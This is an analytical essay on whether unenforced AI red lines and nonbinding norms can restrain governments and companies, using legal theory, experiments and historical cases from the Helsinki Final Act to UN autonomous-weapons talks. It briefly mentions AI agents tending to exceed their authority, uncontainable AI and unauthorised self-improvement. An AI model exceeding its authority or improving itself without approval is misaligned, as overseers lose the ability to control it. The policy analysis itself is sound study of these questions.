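Anthropic defended limits it had written for itself and announced publicly. Some legal scholars think laws can influence people in a similar way even when nobody punishes a breach. They call this an expressive effect, meaning that people respond to a law's message rather than its penalties. If unenforced laws can change behaviour this way, unenforced red lines might too.

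Scholars disagree about how much of the law guides conduct without sanctions. Nadler (2017) describes Frederick Schauer's sceptical view that law rarely affects people's decisions unless it can coerce them. Rasmusen (2015) agrees that coercion seems to dominate, but thinks that a considerable part of the law serves other purposes, such as coordination and information.

### Five mechanisms

Richard McAdams, a law professor in Chicago, has done most to explain two mechanisms, coordination and information. The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* reports his example of a one-way traffic sign, which could work even without penalties or any respect for the law. Drivers who see the sign expect traffic from only one direction, so they follow it to avoid a head-on collision. The sign creates a focal point, an option that people converge on because each expects the others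 to choose it.

A law can also guide conduct by giving people information, even when they have nothing to coordinate. When legislators ban a product, people may infer that it is dangerous, since legislators hear from experts. They may also infer that their neighbours disapprove of it, since politicians seldom ban what voters like. Anyone who cares about the danger or the disapproval will act differently.

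Cass Sunstein, in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), focused on how a law changes the social meaning of an act. Seat belts are a common example. Where few people wear them, a passenger who buckles up may seem to be criticising the driver, but once the law requires belts, she is only following the rules.

Robert Cooter added, in *Do Good Laws Make Good Citizens?* (2000), that people may internalise a legal norm and so feel bad about breaking it even in secret. He thought this could benefit them, because employers and partners prefer people whose honesty doesn't depend on being watched.

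Alex Geisinger and Michael Ashley Stein extended the theory to governments in *A Theory of Expressive International Law* (2007). On their account, governments want the esteem of other governments as well as material gains. Negotiating a treaty shows them what the others approve of, and they may change their conduct to improve their standing in that group.

These mechanisms differ in whether they would still work if nobody could see a breach, which matters a good deal for AI.

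| Mechanism | What changes | Could it restrain a party that can cheat in secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Focal point | What each party expects the others to do | Yes, if the party does best by fitting in with the others |
| Information about risk | How dangerous the act seems | Yes |
| Information about attitudes, and the search for esteem | Whose disapproval the party expects | Only if it fears exposure |
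| Social meaning | What others infer from the act | Only if it fears exposure |
| Internalised norm | What the person wants to do | Yes |

Governments and companies have no conscience, so an internalised norm has to work through the officials and engineers who would carry out the breach.

### Coordination between rivals

Focal points can help even when the parties want different outcomes. Suppose two drivers reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each wants to cross first. Game theorists call this hawk-dove, or chicken. Driver A's payoff comes first in each cell.

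| | B insists | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **A gives way** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability A assigns to B insisting. A gets 3(1 − p) on average from insisting and p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p, from giving way. Insisting is therefore better for A if p is below 1/2. If neither driver can tell what the other will do, each may insist half the time. They then crash in a quarter of their meetings, and each gets 1.5 on average.

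Now suppose a sign gives priority to traffic from A's end. If B expects A to insist, B does better by giving way, since B gets 1 by giving way and 0 by insisting. B obeys a rule that favours A, although no police officer is watching. There are no crashes, and the average payoff rises to 2. A sign that favoured B would have worked equally well.

In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2005) had people play a game of this kind. Some players first received a message highlighting one of the two outcomes in which one side insists and the other gives way. The message bound nobody and changed no payoffs. In one version a mechanical process openly selected the message at random, and in others a third participant selected it. Both kinds of message tended to produce the outcome they highlighted. A person's message worked significantly better than the random one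 only when the researchers had picked that person on merit. So a message can influence conduct without any authority behind it, though the speaker's standing can increase its effect.

The stakes in the laboratory were tiny compared with those of an arms race, but that alone doesn't overturn the result, because multiplying every payoff by a million leaves the best choices the same. However, governments with a great deal to lose can stall, threaten or try to get the sign changed, which the players could not do. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but gives little idea of how strong it would be between the United States and China.

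A more serious limit is that the argument depends on the type of game. McAdams, in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), offers focal points as a solution to coordination problems. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a party that expects its rival to show restraint merely has an opportunity to exploit it. A later pair of experiments, reported in McAdams and Nadler's *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008), fits this view. The experiments held penalties and legitimacy constant, and a legal rule affected how people behaved in a property dispute only when the situation had an element of coordination.

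Even where a focal point could help, a given red line may not become one. In *Richard McAdams’ The Expressive Powers of Law*, Posner complains that game-theoretic models of social norms seemed able to explain too much. The models are better at showing that rational people might cooperate than at showing that they will.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, focal points can still help the other players respond to a breach. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast made the general argument in *What Is Law?* (2012) that people who punish wrongdoing together, without a central authority, first need a common view of what counts as wrong. Suppose that five countries buy a developer's models, and that a boycott hurts the developer only if at least three of them join. Each would join if it expected two others to, but none wants to give up a useful product for a boycott that fails. If the five disagree about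 whether the developer did anything wrong, each will probably expect too few others to join. A published definition of the breach might be enough to start the boycott, even if the text lists no penalties. This weakens the critics' premise that breaches go unpunished, but only for breaches that somebody detects.

### Penalties too small to deter

Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld tested rules with weak penalties in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006). Participants could contribute to a public good, which benefits everybody in a group, including those who contribute nothing. For example, three people might have 20 coins each, with every coin put into a common pot returning half a coin to each of them. If all three contribute everything, each ends up with 30. But anyone who keeps all 20 coins is 10 better off than if they had contributed. A fine of 15 for keeping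 the coins would make contributing worthwhile, but a fine of 5 would not.

Tyran and Feld compared groups that had no rule, a rule with a severe penalty or a rule with a mild penalty. The rule with the mild penalty did not achieve compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much better when the group's members voted for it. The vote led members to expect cooperation from one another, and they tended to obey if they expected many others to.

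This looks encouraging for red lines that developers or governments negotiate for themselves. But groups that vote for a rule may contain more cooperative people to begin with, a selection effect that also troubles research on treaties. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman addressed this in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010) by having a computer override some of the votes. They could then compare people who had voted the same way but whose rule was either chosen by their group or imposed by the computer. The rule still had a larger effect when the group had chosen it. However, unlike an AI red line without penalties, the rule turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game by penalising anyone who exploited a cooperative partner.

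Two other differences may limit how far Tyran and Feld's experiment applies to unenforced international red lines. The mild rule in the experiment carried a small fine, and if it passed, it also bound the people who had voted against it. International law generally binds states only if they consent, so the government or developer that most needs restraining can stay out.

### Citing international law to the public

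If governments or companies care about public opinion, a red line could influence them by changing what the public will accept. Geoffrey Wallace tested part of this idea with a survey experiment in the United States, reported in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013). Reading about international legal commitments reduced respondents' support for torture. The effect was strongest among people whose political views are usually thought to make them least receptive to international law.

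Wallace also varied the features of the law. The precision of the rules and the role of outsiders in enforcing them mattered, but the strength of the legal obligation made little difference. If the same is true of AI, a red line would lose little public support by being nonbinding, but more by being vague or lacking outside enforcement.

Adam Chilton's *The Influence of International Human Rights Agreements on Public Opinion* (2014) examined a less familiar subject, solitary confinement in American prisons. Telling people that the practice conflicted with international law modestly increased support for reform. Two years later, Chilton and Mila Versteeg returned to torture in *International Law, Constitutional Law, and Public Support for Torture*. A bare majority of people who heard no legal argument supported torture. Telling others that it violated international law, or the US Constitution,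 did not reduce support by a statistically significant amount. Such mixed results on a practice as notorious as torture give little reason to expect a large effect from a red line on AI.

These experiments also told people about law they might otherwise never have heard of. Du Pasquier, Hathaway and Patrick (2026), in *How to Talk About International Law So the Public Will Listen*, observe that most people, if they think about international law at all, assume that governments deal with it behind closed doors. Who tells people about the law probably matters too, because, as Nadler argues, people respond to law as members of groups. A voter might find a red line sensible if she hears about it from her own party, but suspicious if she hears about it from the other one.

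### When people can see others breaking a rule

A rule may be worse than useless when everyone can see others ignoring it. For *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg attached flyers to bicycles parked in a Dutch alley with a sign forbidding graffiti. When the walls were clean, 33 per cent of the cyclists littered, and when the walls had graffiti on them, 69 per cent did. In 2011 the same researchers reported that a prohibition sign could itself make further breaches more likely where people could see that others had ignored it. Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker later criticised the methods and statistics of the 2008 study, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But it is plausible that people who see graffiti beside a sign forbidding it conclude that nobody cares what the authorities want.

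Refusing to sign can have a similar effect. At a 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, 35 of more than 80 countries endorsed nonbinding principles, and the United States and China declined, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. About 60 countries had endorsed the text of the previous summit in Seoul. McAdams's information mechanism works in reverse here, since observers can infer that support for such limits is weak, at least among the strongest military powers.

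Where a red line is drawn can also affect how people view the conduct it permits. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that the red lines AI companies promote for warfare "set a remarkably low bar" because they focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons. A company that advertises its refusal to build such weapons may suggest that less extreme uses, such as helping officers pick targets quickly, are acceptable.

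### What international lawyers say about AI

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, made an early case for international AI red lines in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021). He considers comprehensive global regulation of AI unrealistic and probably undesirable. Instead, he would have states agree to prohibit a few activities that violate fundamental norms or seriously threaten other countries. His most obvious candidates are weaponised AI and AI that nobody can contain. He also suggests requiring that people can always trace an AI system's conduct to an entity with a presence in at least one state.

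He calls the weakness of international law "a feature, not a bug", because stricter laws would have fewer adherents and stronger institutions fewer members. But he thinks red lines need enforcement as well as good norms. He doubts that industry would keep to prohibitions voluntarily, and proposes an international AI agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

Chesterman also compares AI with gene-splicing, an earlier success. In 1975 more than a hundred biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss its dangers. They agreed on guidelines for containing their experiments, and agreed to defer some high-risk types they could not be sure of containing. Many countries soon turned the guidelines into laws or conditions of funding. But the biologists had an unusual advantage. Almost all of them worked for public institutions, and most of the world's leading researchers in the field could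 attend one meeting. They were confident that their colleagues would respect a moratorium.

AI researchers met at the same conference centre in 2017 and drew up their own principles, but dozens of other sets now exist, which makes it harder for any one set to serve as a focal point. McAdams thinks legal rules work better than other public statements partly because they are unique. A driver who saw two contradictory signs at the bridge would learn little from either. Sweijs and Romansky (2024) describe the norms for military AI as "a crowded landscape" in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*.

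It is also unclear whether states are the right parties to make these promises. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that AI is moving power from governments to companies, and notes that in one 2022 count, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models. He also cites a UN advisory body's finding that seven wealthy countries had joined all of the prominent AI governance initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. If governments seek esteem, as Geisinger and Stein believe, countries outside these initiatives have less reason to care what the members think. Companies may care more about what their customers and staff think than about the views of either group of countries.

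According to an article on the law and policy site Just Security, existing international law bars states from using AI agents to interfere coercively in one another's affairs, and arguably requires them to take care when they let developers build and deploy such agents on their territory. Chesterman describes this duty as due diligence, which depends partly on what scientists know at the time. A red line could make the duty more demanding, because a government that had signed a statement calling some AI behaviour too dangerous to permit would find it hard to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Another Just Security article describes international law's enforcement mechanisms as "notoriously scarce" but presents its rules as a useful baseline for responsible behaviour.

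The warnings from AI companies in September 2026 gave lawyers a new reason to press for rules. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The German law professor Silja Vöneky says in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that lawyers can turn an agreed red line into fairly watertight legal rules, but that the political and social will is missing.

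When official efforts to develop norms for cyberspace stalled, Harold Koh and other lawyers started the Oxford Process. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting Human Rights in the Age of AI*, the process has produced several statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, each with more than 100 expert signatories, and plans to address AI. Such statements could make a red line clearer before governments agree on one, though governments remain free to ignore them.

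### Testing three AI red lines

The theories and experiments suggest four conditions under which a red line without sanctions is more likely to guide conduct:

- The line is clear enough that different people would agree on whether somebody had crossed it.
- It is so widely known that each party can assume the others know it too.
- The people who announce it have some standing with those it is meant to restrain.
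- Those people care about the opinion of somebody who would notice a breach.

No mechanism needs all four conditions. The random message in the hawk-dove game had no standing behind it, and an internalised norm needs no audience. But a red line that meets none of the conditions has little chance of guiding conduct. The White House accord of September 2026 was announced by a president and widely publicised, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt its controls. Nobody could prove that a company had broken a promise worded that way.

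| Red line | Clear? | Widely known? | Who has endorsed it? | Whose opinion might matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI control over nuclear launch | Yes, for the final decision | Among officials and experts | The American and Chinese presidents in 2024 | Rival nuclear powers and military officers |
| No undisclosed impersonation of humans | Fairly, for chatbots and cloned voices | Fairly | Campaigners and some legislators | Customers, for companies; nobody, for fraudsters |
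| No self-improvement without authorisation | No | Very, since September 2026 | Scientists | Developers' own employees |

The nuclear line makes the best focal point. "A person decides" is a simple rule, and a government that expects its rivals to follow it has less reason to automate its own forces. The speakers had about as much standing as anyone could. But the United States has since weakened the message by voting against the UN resolution on the subject. It had already been inconsistent in 2023, when it included human control of nuclear weapons in the February version of its political declaration on military AI but left it out of the November version that other countries joined. The desire for esteem does little to restrain governments here, because secrecy would keep outsiders from noticing a breach. For the same reason, a breach would not teach other governments that breaking the rule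 is normal. The officers who would have to hand their own role to a machine are probably best placed to uphold the line, if they have come to believe that they shouldn't hand it over.

The line on impersonation would affect companies and fraudsters differently. A company with a customer-service chatbot wants its customers to trust it. Once most companies label their chatbots, an unlabelled one may look like a trick, which is the change in social meaning that Sunstein described. A fraudster who clones a man's voice to rob his grandmother has no reason to care about labels or esteem. But publicity for the rule could still protect her. If it makes her realise that the voice on the phone may be a machine, she can hang up and call her grandson back. The rule would then reduce the harm without changing the fraudster's conduct. However, constant news of scams could persuade advertisers and political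 campaigns, which might otherwise have complied, that everybody breaks the rule.

Self-improvement has had by far the most publicity. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His post had 153 million views in its first 36 hours, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Two of his former colleagues publicly expressed similar fears. Developers need such employees and may find them hard to replace, which gives this audience some power.

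But those employees would struggle to say when their company had crossed the line. The Beijing scientists make an exception for steps that people expressly approve and help with, but it is unclear whether a manager could approve a month of automated research in advance, or how much help would count. A developer could probably satisfy the wording while doing most of what the scientists feared. A clearer rule, such as requiring a named person to approve every training run that an AI system proposes, would give employees something to check, though it would still not restrain a developer determined to win the race.

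Governments may find it easier to agree on how to respond after something has gone wrong. The United States and China agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, suggests that such emergency safeguards may be the minimum common ground. A hotline doesn't prohibit anything, but it works well as a focal point. In an emergency that neither government wants to escalate, both need to know which number to call, and neither gains by calling a different one.

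## How prohibitions spread among states

Most AI red lines would do little unless many governments accepted them, whereas a hotline needs only two. Campaigners usually start with a few willing states and hope the rest will follow once staying out becomes embarrassing. If they are right, breaking a promise that carries no penalty when governments sign it may carry one twenty years later, because most governments will by then disapprove of violators.

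### From campaign to habit

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how prohibitions spread among states. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states, and divides a norm's life into three stages.

In the first stage, norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about how others should behave, try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war, and the first Geneva Convention followed in 1864.

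This stage ends at a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state's support. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them. France and Britain made them, and their support for the ban in mid-1997 may have helped it reach the tipping point.

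A norm cascade follows the tipping point, and states adopt the norm quickly even if nobody at home is demanding it. They do this because governments want to look legitimate and fit in with their peers, and because leaders want to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm, just as few people now discuss whether women should vote.

Women's suffrage took a long time to tip. Twenty states had adopted it by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention launched the American campaign, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The ban on land mines had the support of 60 states in May 1997 and 124 that December. (Finnemore and Sikkink write that the 124 had ratified the treaty, but they must mean signed, because it didn't reach the 40 ratifications it needed to take effect until 1998.)

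The one-third figure is based on a few successful campaigns, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody had explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. Many norms never reach the tipping point. The campaign against alcohol failed, although it shared many organisers with the campaigns for women's suffrage and against slavery.

A cascade can also leave out the states whose behavior a ban is meant to change. Suppose that 30 out of 100 states would sign a ban on a weapon whatever the others did, 50 would sign once a third of all states had, and the other 20 own the weapon and would never sign. The total would stay at 30. If campaigners persuaded four of the hesitant states to sign early, the other 46 would soon follow and bring the total to 80, but the 20 states that own the weapon would still have it.

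Whether the remaining 20 change their conduct depends on how much they care what the 80 think. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the United States, which refused to join the land mine treaty, still felt obliged to explain why it needed mines in South Korea. Petrova goes further and argues that the norms against land mines and cluster munitions spread partly because great powers opposed them. Yet the United States never joined either treaty, and in late 2024 it agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines.

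### Held to their words at Helsinki

If a government endorses a norm only for show, others may use its own words to pressure it to comply. Political scientists call this rhetorical entrapment. Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) uses the idea to explain why the European Union admitted poorer eastern countries although some members had little to gain. Those members had spent decades talking about a united democratic Europe and could not openly object without looking like hypocrites.

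The most famous example is the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed on 1 August 1975. It was not a treaty and had no court or penalties. The Soviet Union was the kind of insincere signatory that critics of red lines have in mind. It mainly wanted the other signatories to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return it agreed to passages on human rights and on freer movement of people and information. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that these passages alarmed some Soviet leaders. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them that they would remain masters in their own house.

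Soviet newspapers printed the text of the Helsinki Final Act, and in May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to collect evidence of violations and send it to the other signatories. Similar groups appeared in several Soviet republics. In Czechoslovakia, the dissidents of Charter 77 cited the Final Act in their founding declaration. The signatories had also agreed to hold follow-up meetings, beginning in Belgrade in 1977, where Western diplomats could raise individual cases.

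For years, efforts to hold the Soviet government to its Helsinki commitments seemed not to work. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and he spent more than nine years in prison, a labour camp and exile. The Moscow group disbanded in 1982, after the authorities had locked up or driven out most of its members. The Soviet government began freeing political prisoners in large numbers only under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989.

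Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Final Act contributed to this collapse by giving dissidents and Western governments a common standard. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), put much more weight on Soviet economic decline and the cost of competing with the West. Other scholars emphasise Gorbachev's own beliefs, especially his refusal to use force in 1989. The Final Act probably shaped the opposition more than it weakened the governments. It helps explain why the opposition so often appealed to promises its rulers had already made, and why it had foreign allies. But it can't easily explain the timing of the change, since the text was the same in 1977 as in 1987.

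Even this modest effect required people willing to go to prison. Employees, journalists and opposition politicians in open societies may be able to invoke AI red lines at less risk, but they too need evidence of violations. Citizens could see that the police had arrested their neighbours, but they can't see how much authority a program has over nuclear missiles. The Helsinki meetings are easier to copy. A declaration that schedules a public review every two or three years needs no inspectors, and it gives critics an occasion to ask each signatory what it has done.

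### Taboos on weapons

A few weapons prohibitions have become taboos, meaning that officials hardly consider breaking them. Scholars most often discuss the taboos on chemical and nuclear weapons.

Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) traces the history of the prohibition on chemical weapons. In 1899 the states at the Hague conference banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915 and could claim that cylinders weren't projectiles. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but provided no inspections, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas if attacked with it. Yet in the Second World War the main powers in Europe didn't use their large stocks against one another on the battlefield.

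Price doesn't think gas is inherently worse than weapons that armies accept. As Finnemore and Sikkink summarise his argument, the association of gas with poison, which states had already prohibited, helped to sustain the ban. The obvious rival explanation is fear of retaliation, since Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and Japan gassed Chinese troops, and neither victim could reply in kind. Jeffrey Legro offered another explanation in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), that armed forces showed restraint when a weapon didn't suit their established way of fighting. The rules against sinking merchant ships without warning were fairly clear, but they broke down early in the Second World War. Iraq and Syria have since used chemical weapons. Both at times denied it, which suggests that they expected disapproval, but not that they feared it enough to stop.

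Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that deterrence alone couldn't explain why the United States hadn't used nuclear weapons against enemies that had none, as in Vietnam and in the Gulf War of 1991. She argued that moral objections and worry about world opinion mattered too. Records from 1953 show President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreeing that they would have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons, which suggests that it constrained them. Sceptics reply that nuclear weapons had few good targets in these wars and that using them might have drawn in the Soviet Union or set a dangerous precedent.

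Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed Americans for *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Respondents read about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria that the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. About one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described a war in which an invasion would kill 20,000 Americans. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which would kill 100,000 civilians, to invading. Nearly 60 per cent said they would approve of such a strike even if it killed two million.

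These surveys make it unlikely that public revulsion would stop a president who thought a nuclear strike would work. They don't refute Tannenwald, because respondents bear no responsibility for their answers, and a taboo could survive among the officers and officials who plan a war. In the 2013 survey, most people rejected the nuclear option when it offered no advantage, but far fewer did when it offered a large one. A new AI norm, much less established than the nuclear taboo, will therefore be weakest when crossing the line looks most useful.

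### Leaving the Mine Ban Treaty

Even a norm that has spread widely can lose ground. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine, which can't formally withdraw during a war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. All five countries that withdrew share a border with Russia, which never joined the treaty. Russia has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine during an invasion that also breaks the norm against conquest.

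The withdrawals are a limited defeat. The treaty still has about 160 parties, and the five states that left gave the required six months' notice instead of cheating, which suggests they took the promise seriously. But Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, long after the cascade, and governments that join late to fit in with their neighbours may have less reason to stay when those neighbours start leaving. The case also fits the assurance game well, since these countries gave up mines when they thought a Russian invasion unlikely and wanted them back when it seemed possible. A cascade can last for decades without a critical state and still depend on what that state does.

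### The military AI summits

Governments have tried to build norms for military AI at a series of summits. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action". They made up 31 per cent of the UN's 193 members, close to Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of one third. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the summit's declaration, and the 35 states that did, out of 85 attending, made up 18 per cent of UN members.

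Although fewer states signed, support for the norm had not necessarily fallen. According to Asia Financial, the new text had 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command, and an adviser on the process said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Tension between the United States and Europe also made other states hesitate to sign anything jointly. A more demanding text with fewer signatories may be worth more than a weaker one with many. However, this text was still nonbinding, and it asked states to share information on oversight only "where consistent with national security".

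The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a norm cascade could not help. But his description fits an assurance game equally well. In that case, the absence of the United States and China did real damage, because other states need to be sure that those two will restrain themselves.

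States can also sign up to a norm without changing their behaviour. Sweijs and Romansky call this "norm signalling" and warn that states may do it to gain reputation or a place in negotiations. They think norms spread more easily when states can verify and enforce them as well as agree to them. The principles signed in Spain would be hard to verify, since armed forces keep most of their AI systems secret.

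### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention come closest to a full test of the norm cascade in AI. Campaigners have sought a treaty since 2013, and the UN General Assembly now votes on the subject every year.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
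| Plenary, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2026, probably First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The two committee votes are the fairest comparison, and support was slightly higher in 2026, though the resolutions change from year to year. The opposition has changed more. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against in 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the same three in October 2026, along with the United States and Israel, and says China abstained. Four of the five countries that later left the Mine Ban Treaty had abstained in 2024, which suggests that fear of Russia was already making them wary of new limits on weapons.

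More than 80 per cent of UN members vote for these resolutions, far more than a third, but no cascade into binding law has followed. A vote for negotiations commits a state to little, and several of the states most likely to build such weapons oppose binding law. The talks also take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single party's objection can stop the talks.

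Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries reached consensus in September 2026 on a text defining these weapons. The text left open whether any instrument would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's work, up from 42 a year earlier.

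A review conference in Geneva then had to decide what to do with it. The Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year, while the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a nonbinding instrument. China favoured a binding one "when conditions have matured", which one French researcher considers a calculated ambiguity. The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to keep working for two years. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the participants settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

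Talks will continue, and states hope to work out an instrument by 2028, so the Russian report of a delay until then is only half right. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* confirms that they didn't decide whether the instrument would be binding, although around 100 countries wanted it to be. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief as saying that the secretary-general had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

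Some observers now want to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the land mine ban did. After the convention produced only weak limits on mines in May 1996, Canada invited willing states to draft a full ban, and they signed it in December 1997. If the 100 countries did the same for autonomous weapons, they could probably have a treaty long before 2028, though without most of the critical states, at least at first. Mines had also been around for decades, and many generals doubted their value, whereas armies are still finding out what autonomous weapons can do. A treaty might discourage smaller countries from buying such weapons and embarrass larger ones that use them against civilians, but it would be much less likely to stop Russia or the United States from building them.

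### Can norms keep up with AI?

Critics who accept that norms can spread without enforcement may still object that they spread too slowly for AI.

| Norm | Campaign or first rule | Later milestone | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for women | 1848 | Adopted by 20 states in 1930 | 82 |
| No chemical weapons | 1899 | Treaty with inspections in 1993 | 94 |
| No anti-personnel mines | 1992 | Treaty signed in 1997 | 5 |
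| Limits on autonomous weapons | 2013 | Still no binding rules in 2026 | 13 so far |

The expert group on autonomous weapons took almost three years to agree on a text after states gave it its latest mandate in late 2023. In roughly the same period, OpenAI published its first rules on dangerous capabilities, rewrote them, and released a model that it rated at its own highest danger level. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in Geneva, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

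Delay can also make agreement harder. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in Ukraine already use AI to steer themselves through the last 500 metres of an attack. Once armies have trained with a weapon and come to depend on it, they lose more by giving it up.

The objection is weaker for some red lines than for others. Finnemore and Sikkink suspected that norms were already forming faster by the late twentieth century because of better communications and more international organisations. Campaigners against land mines needed only five years to win a ban. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness before any army had used them widely, though few armies much wanted them. They did so under the same convention they now use to discuss autonomous weapons. A rule about who must make a decision, such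 as whether to launch nuclear weapons, also stays usable longer than a rule about what a model can do, because it doesn't need rewriting for every new model.

A shock could speed the spread of a prohibition further. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that wars and economic crises often lead governments to look for new norms. The first Geneva Convention came five years after the Battle of Solferino, and the Geneva Protocol came seven years after the end of World War I, in which gas killed tens of thousands of soldiers. An AI disaster might persuade states to adopt red lines, which years of summits have not done.

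The events of 2026 are a discouraging first test of this idea. Months after the Hugging Face attack and shortly before the Geneva conference, a Red Cross official argued that the matter was urgent because AI agents tend to exceed their authority. The United States and Russia still refused binding rules. The attack involved no weapons and apparently killed nobody, so a worse one might have more effect, but some accidents that red lines are meant to prevent could be too large for states to learn from.

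Governments may also draw the wrong lesson from a shock. The Geneva Protocol followed a war in which gas caused great suffering but didn't bring either side victory. Drones have been much more useful in Ukraine, and the countries watching most closely have been loosening their limits on weapons.

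## The Kellogg-Briand Pact and the outlawing of war

The First World War also led governments to renounce war itself, a far more ambitious promise than a ban on gas. Representatives of 15 countries signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in Paris on 27 August 1928. It was named after Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, and Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister. Most of those countries were at war again within about a decade. But Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, argue that the pact helped make conquest rare. If they are right, the pact is the best precedent that defenders of unenforced red lines have.

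### What the parties renounced

In Article I of the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928), the parties condemn going to war over international disputes and renounce it "as an instrument of national policy". In Article II they agree to settle their disputes peacefully, whatever the cause. The pact came into force on 24 July 1929, the date of the last ratification listed in *Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928* (1928), which was Japan's. Eventually 63 nations joined, according to Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, a reprint of a 2017 newspaper article by Hathaway and Shapiro.

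The pact was a binding treaty, but it set up no court, inspectors or sanctions. The only consequence its preamble mentions is that a party resorting to war should lose the treaty's benefits. The other parties would no longer be bound to keep peace with it, much as a player in the repeated game stops showing restraint once a rival has cheated.

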